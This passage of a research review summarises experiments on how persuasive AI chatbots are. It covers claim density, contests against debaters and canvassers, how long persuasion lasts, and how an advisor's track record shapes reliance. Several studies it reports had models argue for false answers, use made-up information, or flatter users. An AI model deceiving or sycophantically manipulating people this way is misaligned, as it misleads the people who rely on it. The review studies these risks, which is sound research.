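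Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That seems right, but the small Llama model relied on a version of a much larger model to choose its replies. The larger model was trained for this on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

Prompting takes much less compute than training. Each conversation used one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and others asked for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to provide facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 percentage points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.3. The moral appeal and deep canvassing prompts were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

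Personalisation added 0.4 pp. The researchers gave the models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party, but no version added more than 1 pp. Every model could already respond to what people typed, so the 0.4 pp measures only the extra effect of supplying personal data in a first conversation. It is weak evidence about the influence of an assistant that remembers its user over weeks.

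These are the main gains in percentage points, with the effect that each one adds to:

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
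| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

"Capability" covers several things. A model of fixed size can become a much better persuader through later training or a single paragraph of instructions. Evidence that capability drives influence therefore doesn't show that influence will grow as fast as model size.

### Why information persuades

Most changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more checkable claims per conversation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when asked for facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

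Claim density can't fully explain the gain. With open-source models, the reward model added only about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.3 pp gain. The reward model presumably also selected replies for other qualities, such as how well they answered the person's objection.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of information more directly by changing one feature of a conversation at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. The standard conversation lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds and presenting the exchange as a debate each made no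 detectable difference, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so these framings may have had smaller effects.

The result for short replies doesn't fit a simple account in which more claims mean more persuasion. Telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its claims from 26 to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead Costello and colleagues estimated a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 6.9, which excludes a loss of that size. Conspiracy beliefs may respond differently from opinions on policy. But it looks as if people need some relevant evidence rather than a large number of claims, and an AI told to be brief may have dropped its weaker points.

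The comparison without facts has a problem too, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse in other ways (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). In *Just the Facts*, the AI without facts told many more stories and spoke more about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do, so the gap of about 7 points is the difference between using evidence and using those substitutes.

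*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a shortcut that Petty and colleagues suspected in Chaiken's results. The experiments on policy opinions don't distinguish between these explanations. The short replies in *Just the Facts* are some evidence against the ideas that each claim adds a fixed amount and that people respond mainly to quantity.

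If people are persuaded because they regard AI as an authority, removing the evidence should have mattered less than it did. Pooling data from three experiments with 2,594 people, Costello and colleagues found that the effect was 2.1 points larger for each additional point of prior trust in AI on a 7-point scale. Trust may have caused that difference, but people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved 10.7 points more than the control group, so evidence worked well even without much trust.

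### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in their conversations from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The share of accurate claims fell in many of the most persuasive conditions. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the older one, but the accurate share of its claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

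AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that this may happen because a model runs out of reliable facts. For example, only eight or ten solid figures may support a particular housing law. A model that tries to make 25 claims in the law's favour has to use weaker material for the rest, and some of that will be wrong.

On this account, false claims are a by-product of making many claims and persuade no better than true ones. The researchers tested this by telling a large Llama model to use made-up information. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with similar numbers of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

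The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Among the uniformly trained models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making models less persuasive. The trade-off appeared when training or prompts pushed a model to say more.

Combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation gave an effect of 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, the combination's effect was 26.1 points. Conversations in the combined condition contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate in the average condition. People therefore heard roughly 16 true claims and 7 false ones, instead of 5 true and 1 false, and could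 have come away with both more knowledge and more false beliefs.

### Newer models

Chen and colleagues compared newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, in November 2025, chatbots argued against participants' existing views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These figures combine both issues and have wide margins of error, but the models ranked in the same order on each issue, and on the minimum wage the gap between Claude and Grok was clearly larger than chance would explain.

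Chen and colleagues attribute the persuasiveness of these models to recent gains in general capability. In their first experiment, four slightly older models shifted people's views on immigration by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Earlier work by Chen and others, using the older Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But more capable models are not always more persuasive. Grok 4, the least persuasive model in the second experiment, scored 50.7% on an expert-level exam, about twice the score of an OpenAI model from three months earlier.

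Asking for facts did not consistently make these models more persuasive. In the second experiment, GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 percentage points when told just to persuade, and 11.0 when told to use information. GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the information prompt, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change, while suggesting concrete actions had the strongest association. GPT-5 often suggested such actions when it had no instructions about information. However, a chatbot may make these suggestions mostly to people it has already persuaded, so the association doesn't show that the suggestions cause persuasion.

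Newer models seem to give more information. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a newer model the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the Levers study. The model made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier conversations, although this was not a controlled comparison of models. Given the results for GPT-5, it's unclear how much the extra claims add to persuasion.

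None of this re-tests the effect of scale, because Chen and colleagues compared finished products, which differ in size, training data and post-training all at once. The estimate of 1.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in scale still rests on models available by May 2025. The newer comparisons are consistent with a developer's training choices mattering a lot, but they don't show whether increasing model size, with the same post-training, would now have a larger or smaller effect than before.

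### Changing minds and changing behaviour

The experiments described so far measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what people did. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 5% of the bonus participants received for taking part.

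The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt, making 15 conditions. The conditions that raised support for a petition most did not tend to produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and in the second experiment, across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was significant. If the same skill lay behind changing opinions and changing behaviour, the two effects should have increased together.

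Information appeared to drive only the change in opinions, not the change in signing. In the first experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did not raise signing any more than they did (12 percentage points compared with 13). In the second experiment, this strategy was the least effective of the eight at increasing signing, with an effect of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

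Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason is that opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, whereas signing rose mostly among those who had. A woman who already wants to end child poverty needs someone to get her to fill in the form, rather than another statistic.

These correlations don't rule out a moderate link between the two kinds of effect. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the interval is wider. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The correlations compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show that people who changed their minds failed to act. The stronger evidence is that information helped with one outcome and not the other in both experiments.

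Attitude change is therefore a poor guide to which model or technique will change behaviour most. Most of the evidence on scale, post-training and claim density comes from attitude ratings, and might look different if researchers had counted purchases, votes or petition signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also infer from the small differences between strategies that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour may be getting people to engage at all. An assistant that people already consult every day has an advantage in getting them to engage, whatever technique it uses.

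### What experiments with strangers leave out

Participants in all these experiments had no prior relationship with the persuader, so the results can't show whether the 3.5 pp gained by the newer GPT-4o would be larger or smaller among people who had relied on it for a year. Part of an effect of 10.6 pp could still come from general confidence in chatbots, since participants already had opinions about AI and some had probably used chatbots for years. Having the control group talk to an AI about something else wouldn't remove this part, because such confidence can only increase persuasion when the AI is trying to persuade.

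A single conversation also favours a persuader that makes many claims. Most of the information is new in a first conversation, but by the fifth about the same housing law, the persuader would have much less to add. False claims also do little to weaken its influence unless the listener catches them on the spot. Someone who repeats a wrong figure to a colleague and is corrected might trust the assistant less the next time, but the experiment ends too early to measure this.

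## Contests between AI and human persuaders

Contests between AI and human persuaders test how much influence comes from the kind of relationship that people can form within minutes. In a first conversation, people can offer things that a chatbot may lack, such as tact, sympathy and a life of their own to talk about. If these matter much between strangers, skilled human persuaders should beat an AI, or at least match it.

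*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, in which AI was on average about as persuasive as humans. Results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the largest contests since then, four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026 with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed with amateurs, debaters and professional canvassers.

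### From online workers to debating champions

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy. Software then paired each person with an AI, a human persuader or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The typed conversations with persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. The AI was instructed to argue with facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the Levers study.

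The first opponents were 132 online workers with no preparation. They raised agreement by 4.7 percentage points, and the AI's effect was 8.2 points larger. To find better amateurs, the researchers held a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 people and invited back roughly the top tenth, with prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. This group raised agreement by 7.2 points, 5.6 less than the AI. The last opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, 4.6 less than the AI.

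Skill helps human persuaders, since the debaters did nearly twice as well as the online workers. But the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the workers. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested whether coaching could narrow the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote slightly longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due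 to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Across both experiments, the highest estimated effect for any of the 275 human persuaders was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's.

The AI lost its lead over coached human debaters when its replies were limited to roughly human length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added an AI that wrote about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. It tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

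The slow AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the fast one. People's ratings of the slow AI's argument strength and of how much they had learned from it were each about 12 points out of 100 lower than the fast AI's, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment were only 6 or 7 points lower. Across 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. The researchers conclude that AI is more persuasive than humans because it provides more information.

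That is probably most of the explanation, but it doesn't quite account for the tie. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. If that was a rise of 54%, they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6, far fewer than the slow AI's 12. The AI lost 4.2 points when it dropped from 37 claims to 12, so on the logarithmic scale it should lose about 3.6 more if it dropped to 4.6. The coached debaters still matched the slow AI, and in shorter conversations (4.7 turns compared with 6.4), so they must have had some other advantage. Perhaps they chose better claims, or dealt better with the person in front of them. The second would be evidence for rapport, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

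People rated the slow AI 7.5 points more human-like, so slowing it may also have changed what they thought they were talking to. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI, so the slow AI could have lost some of its effect because people were more willing to argue with it. The researchers themselves suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. Because the test changed length and delay together, it can't show how much of the 4.2 points came from lost information and how much from people becoming more able or willing to argue.

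### Whether speed counts as capability

An AI's speed has its full effect even in a first conversation with a stranger, so it is part of capability as defined earlier. But speed does little to explain why one model persuades better than another. A small model also writes faster than any human debater but lacks enough relevant material to fill 294 words. Speed helps a model more when it has more knowledge to use.

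The advantage of speed also depends on the medium. The experiment's software stopped everyone from pasting text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Those rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would face neither. People speak much faster than the debaters typed, and a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to hear, so an AI could hardly make three times as many claims as a fluent speaker in the same spoken conversation.

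Spoken AI can change opinions even with short replies. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The study included 616 people, some of them in a control group that only recorded their own views. The researchers capped each of the model's replies at 125 tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word). In two conditions they told the model which position to hold, but they didn't instruct it to persuade. Opinions moved towards whichever side the model took, and moved further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. The experiment didn't compare the model with human speakers, so it doesn't show which would be more persuasive in conversation.

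The AI's whole lead matters to a charity choosing between hiring people to type to donors and running a chatbot on its website, since the speed comes with the chatbot. The comparison with equal message length and delay is more relevant to whether AI argues better than the best humans. In that comparison, leading models did about as well as coached debating champions, which is a high standard but not a superhuman one.

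### Canvassers and real money

Debaters practise winning arguments in front of judges, which may be poor training for changing a stranger's mind. The third experiment therefore brought in 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. They received the ten policy positions a week in advance and were paid £140 an hour. Their effect was 6.9 percentage points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI's and about the same as the tournament winners'. Arguing about policy by text message is presumably quite different from their usual work.

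The fourth experiment was better suited to the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of them asked people to give the same charity some or all of a £1 bonus from the study. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same request, with instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more each.

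Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that choices about such small sums may be weak evidence of how people make real decisions to donate. People may also give away a bonus they have just received more easily than money from their bank account. The result still matters, because a canvasser's usual advantages ought to help most when asking a stranger for money. This result is harder to attribute to the AI's skill at delivering facts than its lead on policy opinions is. The experiment included no slow AI, so it doesn't show how much throughput contributed. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasion on petitions across 15 conditions. The conditions in which people felt they had learned more had larger effects on opinion (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15).

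People in the donation experiment rated their partners on seven ways they might have encouraged giving, such as stirring emotions, making people expect to regret not giving, or helping them plan how to give. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven, with the largest gap for help with planning. The researchers warn that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

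### Rapport between strangers

Human persuaders gained little from trying to connect with people. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. These approaches weren't randomly assigned, and persuaders may have turned to listening when someone resisted their facts. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites a field experiment in which adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

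People in the donation experiment also found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk with. Since they rated the AI as both more informative and warmer, the contests don't compare an informative machine with warm humans. The slow AI scored lower on making people feel understood, which suggests that people feel understood partly because a reply is long and detailed.

Frantzi and colleagues looked for rapport in the transcripts of their study's spoken conversations. They had another model judge whether the AI was sycophantic, meaning that it protected the user's feelings and avoided any real challenge. Sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation but was unrelated to how far their opinions moved. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison.

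Together these results suggest that friendliness within a single conversation adds little to persuasion. They provide much less evidence about relationships, because fourteen minutes with a stranger gives a person no past advice to judge the stranger by and no reason to expect future exchanges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. That group would include human advisers with a good track record.

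Linch thinks AI's overall persuasive ability is somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional, largely because its visible effects seem much smaller than the contests suggest. Tadepalli finds no sign of superhuman persuasion in real campaigns. One reason for the gap could be that the contests paid people to take part, whereas outside them a stranger must first get people's attention.

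### How long one conversation lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policy positions again. The researchers did not preregister a plan for this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of persuasion by chatbots.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
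| AI's effect | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the humans' effect was not. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither those who had talked with the AI nor those who had talked with a canvasser donated detectably more of it than the control group.

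A change that lasts for months is unlikely to be just an attempt to please the researchers. Under the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes that people form without much thought should fade sooner. If the AI had merely overwhelmed people with the number of its claims, its effect should therefore have faded faster than that of the humans. But at the follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', though the difference is uncertain because so little of either effect was left.

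Most of the loss probably comes in the first weeks, and the rest of the effect fades slowly. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 40% of the effect after a month. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but 14% of the AI's effect in the contests remained after a median of about ten months. However, the 40% and 14% figures come from different models and policy issues.

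How long persuasion lasts may also depend on the subject. Linch points to an earlier experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. People often see new arguments about taxes or housing in the news, but someone who learns why a photograph of the moon landing looks odd may not hear about it again for years.

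### A study in which the effect seemed to grow

A smaller experiment appears to contradict this pattern of decay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four scenes and chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs, for the other four.

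The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings in the lenient condition fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people with scenes in the strict condition, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Teng and colleagues conclude that the changes lasted and strengthened.

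But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on an irritable afternoon will probably give a lower score two weeks later even without talking to a chatbot. The study's main measure didn't remove this effect. It counted any movement towards the middle as success for the persuaded scenes, but averaged rises and falls for the control scenes, where drift from the two ends could cancel out.

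Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the control scenes according to their first ratings. Ratings of the control scenes had not changed immediately after the conversation, so the immediate effect looks genuine. Two weeks later, ratings had also fallen for control scenes first rated above 5, while ratings of the persuaded scenes had stayed roughly the same since the conversation. This looks like evidence that the effect faded, at least for leniency, because the effect is the gap between the persuaded and control scenes, and that gap had narrowed. Teng and colleagues instead take it as evidence that persuasion lasted. The results for strictness come from too few people to show whether that effect faded. On a separate rating of how much punishment the person in each scene deserved, the chatbot had a modest overall effect at first and no detectable effect after two weeks.

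Even without that problem, two weeks is a much shorter test than five to ten months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* offers a better comparison because it measured change against a control group. In this 2026 study of 400 participants, conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong, and the effect was as large after 14 days as immediately afterwards. Neither study shows whether such effects would last until the following year.

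### Talking to the same person every day

None of the contests followed people who kept talking with the same persuader, so we can only infer how decay would affect a daily assistant's influence. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of that change remains after a month. At a steady rate, the person loses about 3% of the remaining change each day, or 0.3 points on the first day. A campaign chatbot that never talks to them again would lose most of its effect within weeks, while an assistant that talks with them every day would need to restore only about 0.3 points a day to maintain the full change.

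On this reasoning, repeated contact would increase influence even if people trusted the assistant no more than they trusted a stranger. The relationship would matter because it kept people coming back. Trust could add to the effect by making each reminder more convincing. The assistant's mistakes could also weaken the effect.

Daily conversations can't keep adding as much as the first one did. If each moved the person another 10 points and the change faded at the same rate, the total would eventually exceed 300 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant would run out of new arguments long before that, and the people who were easiest to move would already have moved. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), talking with an animated beluga whale made people choose more sustainable products, but a second session added little, partly because their scores were already high. By contrast, *Dialogues with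 AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that an AI's ability to correct people within a session may have grown over four weeks of use.

An assistant wouldn't need to have a lasting effect to influence many decisions. The man who asked about his pension acted on the answer straight away, so he would have ended up with the same provider even if the assistant's influence on his opinion had gone a month later. A campaign needs the effect of its one conversation to last until polling day, whereas an everyday assistant is often there when its user makes the choice.

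## Experiments on an AI's record of being right or wrong

People who use an assistant every day learn something about how often it is right. To measure how that knowledge affects the assistant's influence, researchers have to assign people to a reliable or an unreliable AI. Jones and colleagues did this in four experiments. Each took a single session, so participants had time to see the AI make several mistakes but not to become attached to it.

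### How the researchers gave an AI a record

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether moving a rock from a floating canoe into a swimming pool makes the pool's water level rise or fall. (It falls.) Students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

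Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned it, true or false. In the first four conversations, which established the advisor's record, a helpful advisor argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one twice, and an unhelpful one never. After each conversation, participants answered the question again, and some then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

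For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Helpful and unhelpful advisors therefore both agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, participants couldn't tell the two apart by counting how often the advisor agreed with them.

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, all 123 students received feedback. The second repeated the procedure with 128 students who received none. In both, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence, so about 40% would have switched by chance. These are the shares who switched to the advisor's answer:

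| Advisor's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong every time | 61% | 89% |

When students received feedback, an advisor's record had a large effect on how readily they followed it. Without feedback, they followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. The groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, but large enough to detect one the size of the 34-point gap in the first experiment.

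Even with feedback, 61% of students gave way to an advisor they had just seen make four mistakes. Trust doesn't explain this, since they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They were unsure of their own answers, and the advisor gave an argument. In the second experiment, trust and reliance also differed. Students without feedback rated the helpful advisor as wrong less often than the unhelpful one (3.0 compared with 4.0 out of 7), but this didn't affect whose advice they took. Their questionnaire answers alone would have given the false impression that they had adjusted their reliance to the advisor's quality.

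The advisor's last answer was false for about half the students. In the first experiment, only 24 students got a false last answer from a helpful advisor, but it talked 96% of them out of a correct answer. An advisor with a good record can therefore persuade people of a false claim. But the record may not have been necessary, since advisors with no confirmed record were almost as persuasive in the second experiment.

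Students learned from feedback how often the advisor was wrong, but not why. They rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as almost equally likely explanations for the unhelpful advisor's behavior, although it had in fact been instructed to mislead them. So even from a well-documented record, people seem to learn much more about an AI's competence than about its motives.

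### A good record compared with a conversation

The third experiment allows the most direct comparison between the effect of a record and the effect of arguing. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to a helpful or an unhelpful AI, with or without feedback. Half had conversations as before, and the others received only a one-line hint in which "the LLM Assistant" stated that one answer was correct, without giving reasons. It was also much harder for the AI to change students' minds on the last question, because it was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI was therefore always arguing for a false answer, and only about 3% of students would have switched by chance.

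Among students who received feedback, 6% followed a hint from an AI with a bad record and 25% followed one from an AI with a good record. In conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. A good record therefore raised the rate by 19 percentage points for hints and 46 for conversations.

Percentage points can mislead in a comparison like this, because a rate near zero has little room to fall and one near 100% has little room to rise. Jones and colleagues therefore analysed log-odds. The odds of switching are the share who switch divided by the share who don't. For hints, they were 0.06/0.94, or 0.064, with a bad record and 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, with a good one, so a good record multiplied the odds by about 5.2. Taking the natural logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 5.2 is about 1.7, which is what a good record added to the log-odds. Calculating the other effects in the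 same way gives this table:

| With feedback | Bad record | Good record | Log-odds added by a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 6% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Conversation | 21% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Log-odds added by conversation | 1.4 | 1.8 | |

On the log-odds scale, replacing a bad record with a good one and replacing a bare assertion with an argument had effects of similar size. Together they raised the log-odds by about 3.5. The argument accounts for 52% of that increase if the record is counted first and 41% if the argument is counted first. In percentage points, its share would be 69% and 25%, respectively, so the order matters much less on the log-odds scale.

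Without feedback, the AI's record had no significant effect. In conversation, 38% of students switched when the AI had a good record and 48% when it had a bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. With hints, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation still added about 1.0 to 1.6 to the log-odds of switching. Arguments worked whether or not students could check them, but the record mattered only when students were told what it was.

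These figures are rough because they come from raw percentages in groups of about 50 people, where the 6% is three students. If two more had switched, the effect of a good record on hints would drop from 1.7 to 1.1. The 95% interval for the 1.7 is roughly 0.3 to 3.0. The researchers' own statistical model, which accounts for differences in question difficulty, gives 2.5 instead of 2.0 for the effect of a good record in conversation.

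The difference of 1.4 to 1.8 also doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because it compares GPT-4.5 making its case with GPT-4.5 making no case at all. A weaker model would presumably have achieved part of that difference, so replacing one model with a better one should have a smaller effect. The contrast in records was extreme too, since no assistant that people choose to use is wrong every time. The table shows that a record can matter about as much as an argument, but it doesn't show how the effect of a better model compares with that of a year of good advice.

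It is less clear whether conversation helped the AI benefit from its good record. If rapport mattered, a good record should have counted for more in conversation than with an impersonal hint. On the log-odds scale it counted for slightly more, but the difference was well within chance. When the researchers measured changes in confidence instead, a good record added 37 points in conversation and 18 with hints, a difference that was only just significant. They suggest that students may just have learned that this source's answers were usually right, much as people learn that a particular thermometer is accurate. If so, most of what a record adds is not specific to a relationship. Percentages are still the relevant measure of how many decisions change, and by that measure a proven AI gained far more by arguing than an unproven one did.

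### The same record for human advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues paired some participants with GPT-5 and others with another participant who had been told which answer to defend. These human advisors were ordinary online workers rather than trained persuaders. Everyone received feedback, and the advisor was right either every time or half the time.

Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. The AI already had more influence in the first conversation, when 83% of people switched to its answer if it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for the human advisor.

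A good record made people more likely to follow the AI but had no clear effect for human advisors. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference could be chance. People had noticed how often the human advisors were wrong, but they didn't rate the consistently correct ones as more reliable.

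One possible reason is that people expect a machine to be consistent, so they treat its past answers as a better guide to the next one. Another is that many human advisors couldn't explain why they were right. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One advisor told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. A participant who hears this and then learns that the advisor's answer was correct may well think the advisor was lucky.

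If that is the reason, a track record adds more influence when the advisor is more capable, because an advisor needs some skill to get credit for being right. This would be the positive interaction that the equation at the start of this report allows for. But the AI and human advisors differed in much more than skill. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the people who talked to it realised it was an AI. A better test would compare a strong model with a weak one that has the same track record.

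### The trust people bring with them

Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and relied on it less when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected students to be wary at first and to defer to the AI once it had proved reliable. The researchers conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it.

The hints in the third experiment show students' initial trust in the AI most clearly, because they contain no argument. In the feedback groups, about 30% of students changed their answer to follow the first hint, before the AI had any record. They had been very confident in their original answers, so only 6 or 7% would have switched by chance. By the fourth question, 28% still followed the AI that had been right each time, but only 4% followed the one that had been wrong each time.

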